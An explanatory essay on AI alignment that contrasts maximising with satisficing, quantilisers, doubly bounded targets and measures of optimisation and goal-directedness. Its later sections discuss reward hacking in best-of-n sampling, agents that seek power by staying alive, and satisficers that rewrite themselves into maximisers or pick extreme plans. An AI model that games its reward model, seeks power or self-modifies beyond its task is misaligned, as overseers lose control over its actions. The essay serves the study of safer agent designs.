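If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least as high as that of M. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary.

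We derive the utility function from the preferences. Suppose the commuter is indifferent between taking route C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of F. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(F) = 0, then u(C) must be 0.6. She may never have thought of the number 0.6, and the theorem doesn't show that she calculates utilities or searches for the highest one.

It also doesn't show that an agent must satisfy the axioms. Bewley's decision-maker violates completeness, because she can't rank some options, yet nobody can get her to trade in a cycle that loses her money. Heitzig added that people with cyclic preferences lose money only if they always act on them. The airline passenger, for example, might well refuse the third or fourth swap.

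The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. In Grace's example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris. But if outcomes can include everything that happened along the way, the same explanation could cover any cycle, even a passenger paying to change seats three times and ending up in her original one. No cycle then has to count as a loss, and the utility function is trivial again.

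A satisficer can satisfy the axioms without wanting the fastest route. Suppose the commuter considers all routes of 40 minutes or less equally good, and all slower ones equally bad. Her utility function can be 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D, E and F, and any acceptable route maximises it. So the commenter was right that a satisficer can have a utility function. But this function gives her no reason to leave C for A, whereas travel time does. (If travel times were uncertain, maximising it would mean maximising her chance of arriving within 40 minutes, which Heitzig's own designs avoid.)

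#### Pressure to become consistent

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. Consistency could still make some behaviours more likely than others, even if every behaviour is possible for a consistent agent. And an agent whose behaviour fits some function can still conflict with its own preferences.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers may also correct it, or more consistent competitors may displace it.

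Grace guesses that such corrections usually make agents more goal-directed, because an inconsistent agent wastes effort working against itself. But the strength of this pressure is unknown, and Grace points out that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

The pressure can also come from a mismatch between a program and its owner. Grace notes that if you refuse to pay $13 for a ball and your program buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. Similarly, the program that buys the $499 flight is consistent if its only goal is a fare under $500, but its customer would like to save the other $99 and so has a reason to replace it with a program that minimises the fare. A designer who wants an agent to keep satisficing therefore has to expect its users to push it towards optimising.

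How far the pressure reaches depends on whether an agent cares about results. In a discussion of Shah's post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one participant imagined a pretend stock market full of teenagers who only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would pass up easy profits. Another replied that these players would soon run out of money, and more consistent traders would then set the prices. Both seem right about this market, but the second point applies to an AI agent only if something removes agents that forgo gains.

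### What selected the behaviour

Heitzig replies that a program can be functionally equivalent to a maximiser without being one. He uses "maximisation" to mean the activity of starting with a function and searching for the option with the highest value. In the trivial construction, the program comes first, and somebody then makes up a function to fit it. Similarly, one can construct a reward function for which a learned policy is optimal, but the learning process may have produced that policy in an entirely different way.

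Another participant in Heitzig's thread argued that people do maximise their estimated future reward, although badly and with a function that keeps changing. Heitzig asked what it means to "have" a utility function. If it means that the brain stores one and tries to maximise it, he wanted evidence. If it means only that people act as if they had one, he considered that a modelling assumption that economists make despite the psychological evidence.

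This participant also called optimisation a red herring, because a highly competent agent with goals different from ours would be dangerous whether or not it maximised anything. Heitzig agreed that powerful agents are a problem in themselves, but he had yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximising agent would be just as likely to seek power. Agreeing on a definition of maximising would not end this dispute, because neither position depends on it.

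People on LessWrong have also discussed whether satisficing is really optimisation that takes time and effort into account. One answer was that anyone who makes decisions must be optimising something, and that a satisficer just gives less weight to a thing once she has enough of it. This fits a traveller who stops checking fares when another check would take more time and effort than it is worth, but not one who buys the first ticket within her allowance without considering the time and effort of checking. Another answer was that every decision process pushes the world towards some state, so the only way not to optimise is not to decide. By that definition, a person who picks a route by rolling a die is also optimising.

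### Four test cases

Heitzig's definition concerns the process that selected the behaviour, which can be the agent's own reasoning or the algorithm that trained the agent. The definition gives a clear answer in some simple cases.

The commuter could take her routes from a lookup table, such as a card in her car that lists one for each day of the week. Reading the card involves no search. Her routes still came from a search for the optimum if a friend filled in the card by running Dijkstra's algorithm on each day's traffic, but not if he copied down his own habits. Both methods could produce the same card, which would be equally safe either way. How the card was made matters only if nobody has checked every entry, because a search for the shortest time is more likely to have included a dangerous short cut.

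A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 compares a reading with two limits. It never compares possible actions, so it is not an optimiser, though it acts as if it maximised a function that is highest between 19 and 21. A controller that simulates tomorrow's heating and picks the cheapest schedule is an optimiser, even if the room feels the same.

Two commuters each switch from E to D. One planned a single swap. The other planned to continue until no swap helped, but stopped after one because they moved house the next day. Under Heitzig's footnote, only the second commuter was optimising, though their journeys were the same. The commenter's test case was a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible but pauses for one second in every hundred. Under the process definition, it is still an optimiser despite the pauses, because it chooses its actions by searching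 for those that make the most paperclips.

A neural network can learn to drive by adjusting its internal numbers to increase a reward. Once trained, it may turn each camera image into a steering command without comparing alternatives. Heitzig's definition covers this network because its learning algorithm maximised a function. But taken literally, the definition covers nearly every neural network, including one that learns to hit a moderate target by minimising its error. His project's narrower ban, on maximising functions of the world, might still allow minimising that error, but someone would then have to decide which training objectives are about the world and which are only about the program.

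The process definition works best for people who know how a program runs and how its makers produced it, since an outsider often sees only the results.

### Optimisation measured in bits

Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, to measure optimisation by how small a target the result hits. Count the options at least as good as the result, divide by the number of all options, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

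bits = −log₂ (options at least as good / all options).

Each extra bit halves the share of options that are at least as good as the one being scored. Route A is the best of six, so its share is 1/6 and its score is 2.58 bits. If the options are not equally likely, the share is the total probability of the options that are at least as good. The last column of the table assumes that the commuter would by default take E half the time and each of the other routes 10% of the time.

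| Route | Share at least as fast | Bits | Bits if E is the default half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2.58 | 3.32 |
| B | 2/6 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| C | 3/6 | 1 | 1.74 |
| D | 4/6 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| E | 5/6 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| F | 6/6 | 0 | 0 |

This makes sense of the advice to "optimise less hard", and it places improvement fairly low on the same scale. Switching from E to D gains about a third of a bit when all routes count equally, and more than a bit when E is the usual choice.

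But the scores depend heavily on which options are included. Without F, route A scores only 2.32 bits and E scores 0. With F and 26 even slower roads included, A scores 5 bits, and the commuter who stays on E out of habit scores 2.68, more than she got for finding the best of six. The scores depend just as much on the default. If a navigation program would have sent her along A 90% of the time anyway, taking A scores only 0.15 bits.

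Even a commuter who rolls a die to choose among the six routes scores about 1 bit on average, so a single trip along C is no evidence that she was trying to save time. The scale also has no upper limit when the set of options is infinite. According to *draft introduction to optimization*, if the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1 and lower is better, a result of exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits.

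The measure also requires knowing what the agent wants, so the trivial function can still make any outcome look optimised. If we suppose that someone wanted exactly the sequence that thirty coin tosses produced, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing an agent's goal and its power shorten the description of what happens. Specifying a wish for one sequence of thirty tosses takes about 30 bits, so supposing that somebody wanted it doesn't shorten the description. By contrast, "she wants to get to work quickly" is short and can be used to predict a thousand journeys.

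A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a surprising result isn't always evidence of an optimiser. Suppose any optimiser at work would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a result of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 times. A result is evidence of an optimiser only if it is more likely with one than without one.

Bits measure only rank, so B would score 1.58 whether it took 34 minutes or 35.9. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews attempts to account for the size of the gains but does not arrive at a satisfactory measure. One attempt replaces the share of options with a share of the value they provide above the worst outcome. With F as the worst route, A then scores 1.93 bits, but adding an imaginary route that takes 1,000 minutes and has no chance of being chosen raises the score to 2.57.

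Bits also don't measure effort. A satisficer who takes A because it is the first road she tries scores the same as a program that proves A is the fastest. In a comment on the 2023 review, a reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press but have vastly different scores. This is a serious defect if the aim is to ban searching, but it may be an advantage for someone worried about extreme results, which can do harm however little effort they took.

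### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, towards a smaller *target set*, even after disturbances. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, the next steps correct the error and the program still reaches the same answer.

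Flint uses this to exclude a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised against other definitions. A water molecule outside the bottle doesn't return to it, so the target set is the same size as the basin. This holds even though the cap keeps molecules in an unusually small region, which might suggest a high score in bits. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly. Adding a robot that carries the ball over obstacles makes the system more robust, so Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

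His definition distinguishes between the two commuters who both stopped at D. The one who keeps making helpful swaps ends at A or C wherever she starts, and if roadworks force her onto another route for a week, she works her way back to one of them. The one who planned a single swap has no such tendency. A list of turns that an exact planner prints in advance is not robust either, because one wrong turn makes it useless. A table that gives the next turn at every junction still gets her to work after a wrong turn, even if the table came from somebody's habits.

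Flint's definition differs greatly from Heitzig's. A house thermostat qualifies under Flint's, since the temperature returns to its range after someone opens a window. So does a satisficer who looks for another route whenever hers takes more than 40 minutes. Flint explicitly includes a tree, which grows back after someone cuts off its branches, though nothing in it searches for a maximum. But a network that identifies faces in a single pass doesn't qualify, even if training optimised it. If Heitzig's first law used Flint's definition, it would forbid reliable satisficing.

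One reader asked whether the definition misses programs that solve a problem in one step, such as finding the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve by algebra. Such a program returns an exact optimum without producing a series of improving estimates that could be disturbed. Another reader found it unclear how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. The target set contains two of the six routes for the commuter who makes swaps and three for the satisficer.

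### Measures of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal predicts what an agent does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. For each average score the agent could achieve on the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They find which of these policies best predicts the agent's choices, then subtract the accuracy of random guessing from that policy's accuracy.

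In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best of these policies assigns the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit in base-2 logarithms.

Applied to a commuter who takes the same route every day, with travel time as the supposed goal, the measure gives quite different results from Yudkowsky's:

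| Route taken every day | Yudkowsky's measure, bits | Goal-directedness towards short trips, bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| B | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| C | 1 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.58 | 0 |
| E | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| F | 0 | 2.58 |

D scores zero because 41 minutes is exactly what she would average by choosing at random. F scores as high as A because always taking the slowest road is just as unlikely to be an accident, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign could mark such cases. The measure doesn't detect improvement. D is faster than E but scores lower, because the formula doesn't use D's baseline.

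These scores assume that the goal is a short trip. If any utility function over routes is allowed, every row becomes 2.58, since some function puts E first. This is the trivial function again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the agent's own actions out of the function and scoring only their effects. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Scoring only effects isn't enough in the commuter's case, because each route has a different travel time and a function of time can still put 45 minutes first. Functions that prefer longer trips would also have to be ruled out.

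They also found that an optimal policy scores lower when its goal is easier to reach, because more policies then do well by chance. A satisficer with an easy standard will therefore look less goal-directed than one with a strict standard, even if both use the same procedure.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Xu and Rivera, scores how goal-directed a policy is by comparing two ways of generating policies, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed ones. The score is the policy's likelihood under that method divided by its likelihood under the other, which might pick policies at random. Yudkowsky's reader had asked for this comparison, but the result depends on which two methods one chooses.

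An agent may also fail because it lacks ability. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring first what a language model can do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. On this measure, a commuter who has never heard of route A could count as fully goal-directed when she takes B.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin can produce the same play. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. The same problem arises with satisficing, since a commuter who takes A every day may want the fastest route or any route under 32 minutes, and only a change in the available roads would show which.

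In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids with walls, and compared its moves with the shortest paths. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. It also moved towards objects that resembled goals. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

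Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called *probes*, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and its goal were, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible given the map's errors. Probing comes closer to testing Heitzig's definition than any score based on behaviour alone. But a network can contain a plan without having compared it with others, and only evidence of such a comparison would show that it was searching for the shortest path.

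## Choosing at random among the better options

A satisficer has to guess her aspiration level if she doesn't know what results are possible. The commuter can avoid guessing a number of minutes by setting her standard as a rank. She might accept any of the fastest 5% of routes across a city, however long they take.

### Good enough by rank

A fairly small random sample will probably contain a route in the top 5%. Each draw misses the top 5% with probability 0.95, so 59 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The chance that at least one succeeds is just over 95%, whether the city has a thousand routes or a billion. She would have to check 950,000 of a million routes to have a 95% chance of seeing the single fastest one.

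*Ordinal optimisation* makes use of this difference. The engineer Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues introduced it in 1992 to ease hard problems in designing systems by simulation. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) describes it as an approach for cases with "little hope" of finding the global optimum. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Selecting Top-m Alternatives* (2021), it rests on the idea that ranking options correctly is easier than estimating their values, and that finding some good options is easier than finding the best.

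Suppose one route takes ten minutes longer than another, and predictions for both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five minutes. Each prediction comes within two minutes of the truth only 31% of the time, but the two predictions put the routes in the right order 92% of the time.

*Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) gives the formal version. A person draws n options, keeps the m with the best noisy scores, and succeeds if at least one of them is truly in the top share α. She can then examine those m options more carefully. If α is 5% and she draws 59 options, keeping one gives a 95% chance of success when the scores are perfect. When the scores are worthless, keeping ten gives only a 40% chance, the same as drawing ten at random.

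A good rank doesn't guarantee a good result. If one lottery ticket in a thousand wins, nearly all of the best 5% are losing tickets. Rank also depends on which options are in the pool, and so does Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits.

### The quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), used the ranking of options to design a safer agent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of options. A *base distribution* D determines how much each option counts towards that fraction. For example, D(a) might be the probability that a person would choose option a.

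*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantiliser exactly. The program ranks the options by score and, starting from the top, adds up each option's base probability D(a) until the total reaches q. Each option above this cut-off gets probability D(a)/q, the option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and the others get none. With equal weights on the six routes and q = 0.4, the quantiliser takes A and B with probability 5/12 each and C with probability 1/6.

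No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing a, then for any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_D[c].

A quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution. That limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, so the bound also covers dangers that nobody thought to list.

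Suppose the commuter gives all six routes equal weight, and route A has a hidden cost equivalent to 12 minutes of travel.

| q | Possible routes | Mean travel time | Expected hidden cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | all six | 41 | 2 | 43 |
| 1/2 | A, B, C | 33.3 | 4 | 37.3 |
| 1/3 | A, B | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| 1/6 (optimiser) | A | 30 | 12 | 42 |

In every row, the hidden cost is as high as the bound allows because all of it falls on the fastest route. A quantiliser with q = 1/2 does best here, but a designer who doesn't know about the hidden cost can't know to choose that value.

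The protection comes from the random choice. A satisficer who always takes C meets her 40-minute limit, but she takes it six times as often as she would under the base distribution D. If the hidden cost were on C, she would lose all 12 minutes, like the optimiser in the table. Taylor proved that if a strategy makes some option t times as likely as it is under D, the expected cost from a problem that affects only that option is also t times as high. Among strategies that keep this ratio to t or less for every option, the quantiliser with q = 1/t gets the highest expected score.

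The bound fails if options can have hidden benefits as well as hidden losses. Suppose A has a hidden loss of 12 and F a hidden benefit of 12. These cancel out under the base distribution, but a quantiliser with q = 1/2 never picks F, so its average hidden loss is 4. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee survives if hidden benefits are limited. If neither benefits nor losses are limited, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or optimising.

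### What the base distribution has to provide

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples, whereas someone who picks the "best" apple by a faulty measure may be choosing among only rotten ones. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from.

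One could base the starting probabilities on people's behaviour, but then their habits would affect what the quantiliser chooses. Suppose the commuter takes E half the time and each other route 10% of the time. With q = 1/2, the quantiliser takes A, B, C, D or E with equal probability, and the average trip rises from 33.3 minutes to 37.2. If she always took E, an accurate prediction of her behaviour would put all the probability on E, so the quantiliser would always take E too.

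Some tasks may need a plan that people would hardly ever try. If one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing a cure. A smaller q would raise that limit but also loosen the bound on harm. *Embedded Agency* warns that a designer who keeps lowering q may see performance improve until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

Heitzig doubts that harmful plans are rare enough for random choice to avoid them. Suppose 1% of the plans in the base distribution are disastrous and score better than all the others. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then picks a disastrous plan 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always does. The bound holds in both cases, but it is a multiple of a risk that was already too high. Taylor's answer is to use a base distribution in which such plans are very rare, but whoever supplies the distribution must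 then make sure that they are.

#### Many decisions in a row

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increase in risk can compound with each choice. Suppose some harm occurs only if the commuter takes route A on all five days of her working week. If she chooses with equal probability among the six routes every morning, the chance of this is 1 in 7,776. If she quantilises every morning with q = 1/2, the chance is 1 in 243, which is 32 times as high because the factor of 2 applies five times.

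She could keep the total factor at 2 by quantilising over plans for the whole week. Heitzig objects that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a program soon can't rank more than a small share of them. Choosing among six routes each day for 30 days gives about 2 × 10²³ plans.

Sampling partly answers this objection. The program can draw N complete plans from the base distribution and pick at random from the best m. Each draw is plan a with probability D(a), and the program picks that draw with probability at most 1/m. Over all N draws, the probability that it picks plan a is therefore at most (N/m)·D(a). If it draws 100 plans and picks from the best ten, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, however many plans exist. The program still has to predict the results of 100 complete plans, and a very small q would require a very large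 sample.

### Tests on learning programs

Early experiments with quantilisers used simple games. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a program moved around a small grid where one square reported the highest reward but was worthless. Ordinary learning methods could not overcome the false reward, but quantilising helped. Carey tested three games with misleading scores, including one that rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to hop forward. Maximisers exploited the score in all three games and did worse than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. In pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

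More recent tests use *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers, a second program called a *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is the sampling rule with m = 1, so hidden harm can be at most n times that of the language model alone. This limit offers little protection when n is large. If the reward model is wrong about the 5% of answers it scores highest, best-of-59 sampling has a 95% chance of choosing one of them. A quantiliser with q = 0.2 would have only a 25% chance.

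Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested a case like this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. A small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The researchers treated the reward model's scores as correct except among the highest-scoring answers, where the researchers made true quality fall as the score rose. As n increased, the true quality of the chosen answer first rose and then fell.

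They compared this with *soft best-of-n*, which picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λ·rᵢ), where rᵢ is the answer's score. If λ is zero, all n answers are equally likely, and if λ is very large, the method nearly always picks the highest-scoring one. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^λ times as likely as under the language model alone, however large n is. When the reward model was wrong about only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave true quality about 10% higher than best-of-n did, for n of about 50 or more.

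In a second experiment, the errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and treated an established reward model's scores as the true quality. They then trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons of answers. Some runs included 25% label noise to simulate disagreement among people. Where stronger selection eventually lowered true quality, the right λ kept quality at its peak. Where a small model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

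To find the right λ, however, they needed either true scores for a sample of answers or a search over different settings. A designer who can't get those scores or run that search can't tell where performance peaks. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier result with the same level of label noise, in which performance declined once n exceeded 16, but the peak could differ for another task or reward model.

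Rare flaws in the reward model are less of a problem when n is small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return answers that the language model wrote, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one. If one answer in 1,000 tricks the reward model, a sample of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing such an answer, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

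*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots from images and instructions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates, the better soft settings raised this by about eight or nine points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and limiting safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

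These tests support the general idea of limiting selection, but soft best-of-n isn't a quantiliser. A quantiliser excludes all answers below a cut-off, whereas soft best-of-n weights every answer by its score. In a discussion on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, one participant described training a quantiliser as an open problem.

### Mild optimisation

Yudkowsky uses the term *mild optimisation* for a broader aim that quantilisers only partly meet. In his example, someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops. It doesn't cover galaxies with pink cars or try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

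Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, distinguishes mildness from *low impact*, which means changing little else in the world. An agent could paint the car while searching as hard as possible for the plan with the smallest side effects, and it would exploit any flaw in how its designers measured them. A mild optimiser would get the impact fairly low and stop there. Mildness isn't enough either, because a plan that took little effort to find might still turn the galaxies pink. Yudkowsky therefore wants both properties, along with a small and clearly achievable goal.

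Satisficing doesn't guarantee mildness. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximises expected utility, it gains nothing from a second pink car, but it may still use enormous resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it may stop early, but it may also choose an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance, since that plan also meets the threshold.

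One such plan is to build a maximiser and let it do the painting. A satisficer can approve of staying as it is, but it can equally approve of becoming a maximiser, so Yudkowsky calls satisficing *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*.

If building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantiliser has some protection against doing so, because it can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q. But people use optimisation software every day, so a base distribution copied from them would have to give running a route planner a much higher probability than building a powerful maximiser.

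### Whether a quantiliser is an optimiser

Heitzig classes quantilisers as optimisers of a *regularised* reward, which is a reward with a penalty for departing from some standard behaviour. Taylor's theorem supports this classification. Among agents that make no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, a quantiliser gets the highest expected score. We can write this as a reward with no penalty within that limit and an infinite penalty beyond it. We can state this reward before knowing what the agent will do, unlike the trivial function that any program maximises.

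But a program can follow the rule without searching for that maximum. It can draw 100 plans, rank them and pick one of the best ten at random. Under Heitzig's process definition, this is closer to satisficing than to maximising, because the program never looks for the best plan or the best set of probabilities. His reason for the ban was that an optimiser may seek out an extreme that its designer overlooked. The quantiliser makes any such extreme at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, whether or not we call the quantiliser an optimiser.

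### Whether non-maximisers seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that avoiding maximisation doesn't remove an agent's tendency to seek power. It introduces the argument with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Surviving counts as seeking power here because it keeps more options open.

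Suppose an agent values the three outcomes, death and two that follow survival, at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death comes first in two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser dies under two orders and survives under four. If survival led to 99 different outcomes instead of two, the ratio of survival to death would be 99 to 1.

The argument applies to any decision rule that is *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging the values can change its choice from death to survival. If each arrangement that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two arrangements share any of these, then at least n times as many arrangements lead to survival as to death. The table gives the chance of survival under four rules. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, and the quantiliser has equal base weights and q = 1/2. The cautious satisficer uses the same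 threshold as the satisficer but chooses death whenever death meets it.

| Value of death | Maximiser | Satisficer | Quantiliser | Cautious satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The first three rules have the same average because they distinguish between outcomes only by their values. Over all six orders, each outcome takes each value equally often, so each rule chooses each outcome a third of the time, even if it uses a lower standard or chooses at random.

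Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to agents that learn, using the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can teach an agent many different tasks. But their result counts possible goals and does not give the probability that a real agent will seek power. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling values at random, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent whose goal they chose carefully.

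Turner has also claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids these tendencies. Heitzig accepts the argument for maximisers, satisficers and quantilisers, but he has seen no formal proof of the wider claim. He suspects the wider claim assumes that an agent chooses uniformly at random from some set of plans. His own agents would choose among acceptable plans by safety criteria, such as how much power a plan gives them.

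The argument depends on a rule whose choices shift when the values do. Random choice isn't quite the assumption that matters, since the argument also covers maximisers, which don't choose at random. Heitzig's remedy can still work, because a safety criterion that stays the same when the goal changes makes the rule less retargetable. The cautious satisficer survives under only two of the six orders, the ones in which death fails to meet its standard.

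A quantiliser can avoid the argument's conclusion in the same way if its base distribution favours giving up power. With 90% of the base probability on death and 5% on each fruit, a quantiliser with q = 1/2 survives at most 20% of the time, however it ranks the three outcomes. Both remedies require a designer who can recognise which plans give an agent power. The cautious satisficer will still choose a plan that keeps it in power if no other plan meets its standard.

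## Agents that aim at a target range

Building a maximiser is only one of many plans that can satisfy a bare threshold. A limit of 40 minutes defines which results are good enough, but doesn't restrict how a program may reach them.

### What a threshold leaves open

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. Its goal is only to reach a target expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well, because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. So if some complicated plan reaches the target, the satisficer can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser, which may well be simpler than following the plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume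 satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have a very reliable way to rule this out.

One reader asked why a satisficer that already meets its target would change, and another described a case in which it has a reason to. Sally, a satisficer, aims for an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she declines the nine. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would decline the nine and take the ten, and so could expect nine before the toss, which gives Sally a reason to become one.

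Sally could also decide before the toss to refuse the nine, without rewriting anything. Armstrong inferred from this that a satisficer who plans ahead already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Sally does so here because only the best strategy reaches her target. With a target of 8.5, she could take the nine. Yudkowsky says that satisficers are reflectively consistent, and the example still explains why Armstrong disagrees.

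By 2015 Armstrong thought the main problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, or it could turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, provided the maximiser would press the button too. It could also send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All these plans meet the target, so a designer who expects the agent to do no more than necessary has to build that in separately.

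Robert Miles, as Heitzig understands him, also objects that an agent with a threshold to reach will maximise its probability of reaching it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the pink car.

Whether this objection applies depends on what has to reach the threshold. If an *expected* nine paperclips is enough, an agent may accept a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. If it instead maximises the expected value of a score that stops rising at nine paperclips, it will reject that gamble, but it will keep working to make reaching nine more certain.

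### Adding an upper limit

In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which keeps its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser of that utility, because it might then exceed the upper limit. But if outcomes don't depend on chance, it could turn itself into a maximiser of a different function, one that is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. Armstrong didn't think the design was directly useful.

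Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, builds on the same kind of goal. In its example, the operators of a powerful system that manages the climate would ask it to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP. The project distinguishes this from satisficing because a temperature can be too low as well as too high, whereas a satisficing agent stops before it reaches the maximum even though more would still be better.

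For goals that are either achieved or not, Heitzig proposes that the user specify a probability of success well below 100%. This is meant to answer Miles's objection. However, a minimum probability still allows extreme plans that are almost certain to succeed. A range of 95% to 98% would exclude them, but if the task is easy, the agent might then sometimes have to fail on purpose.

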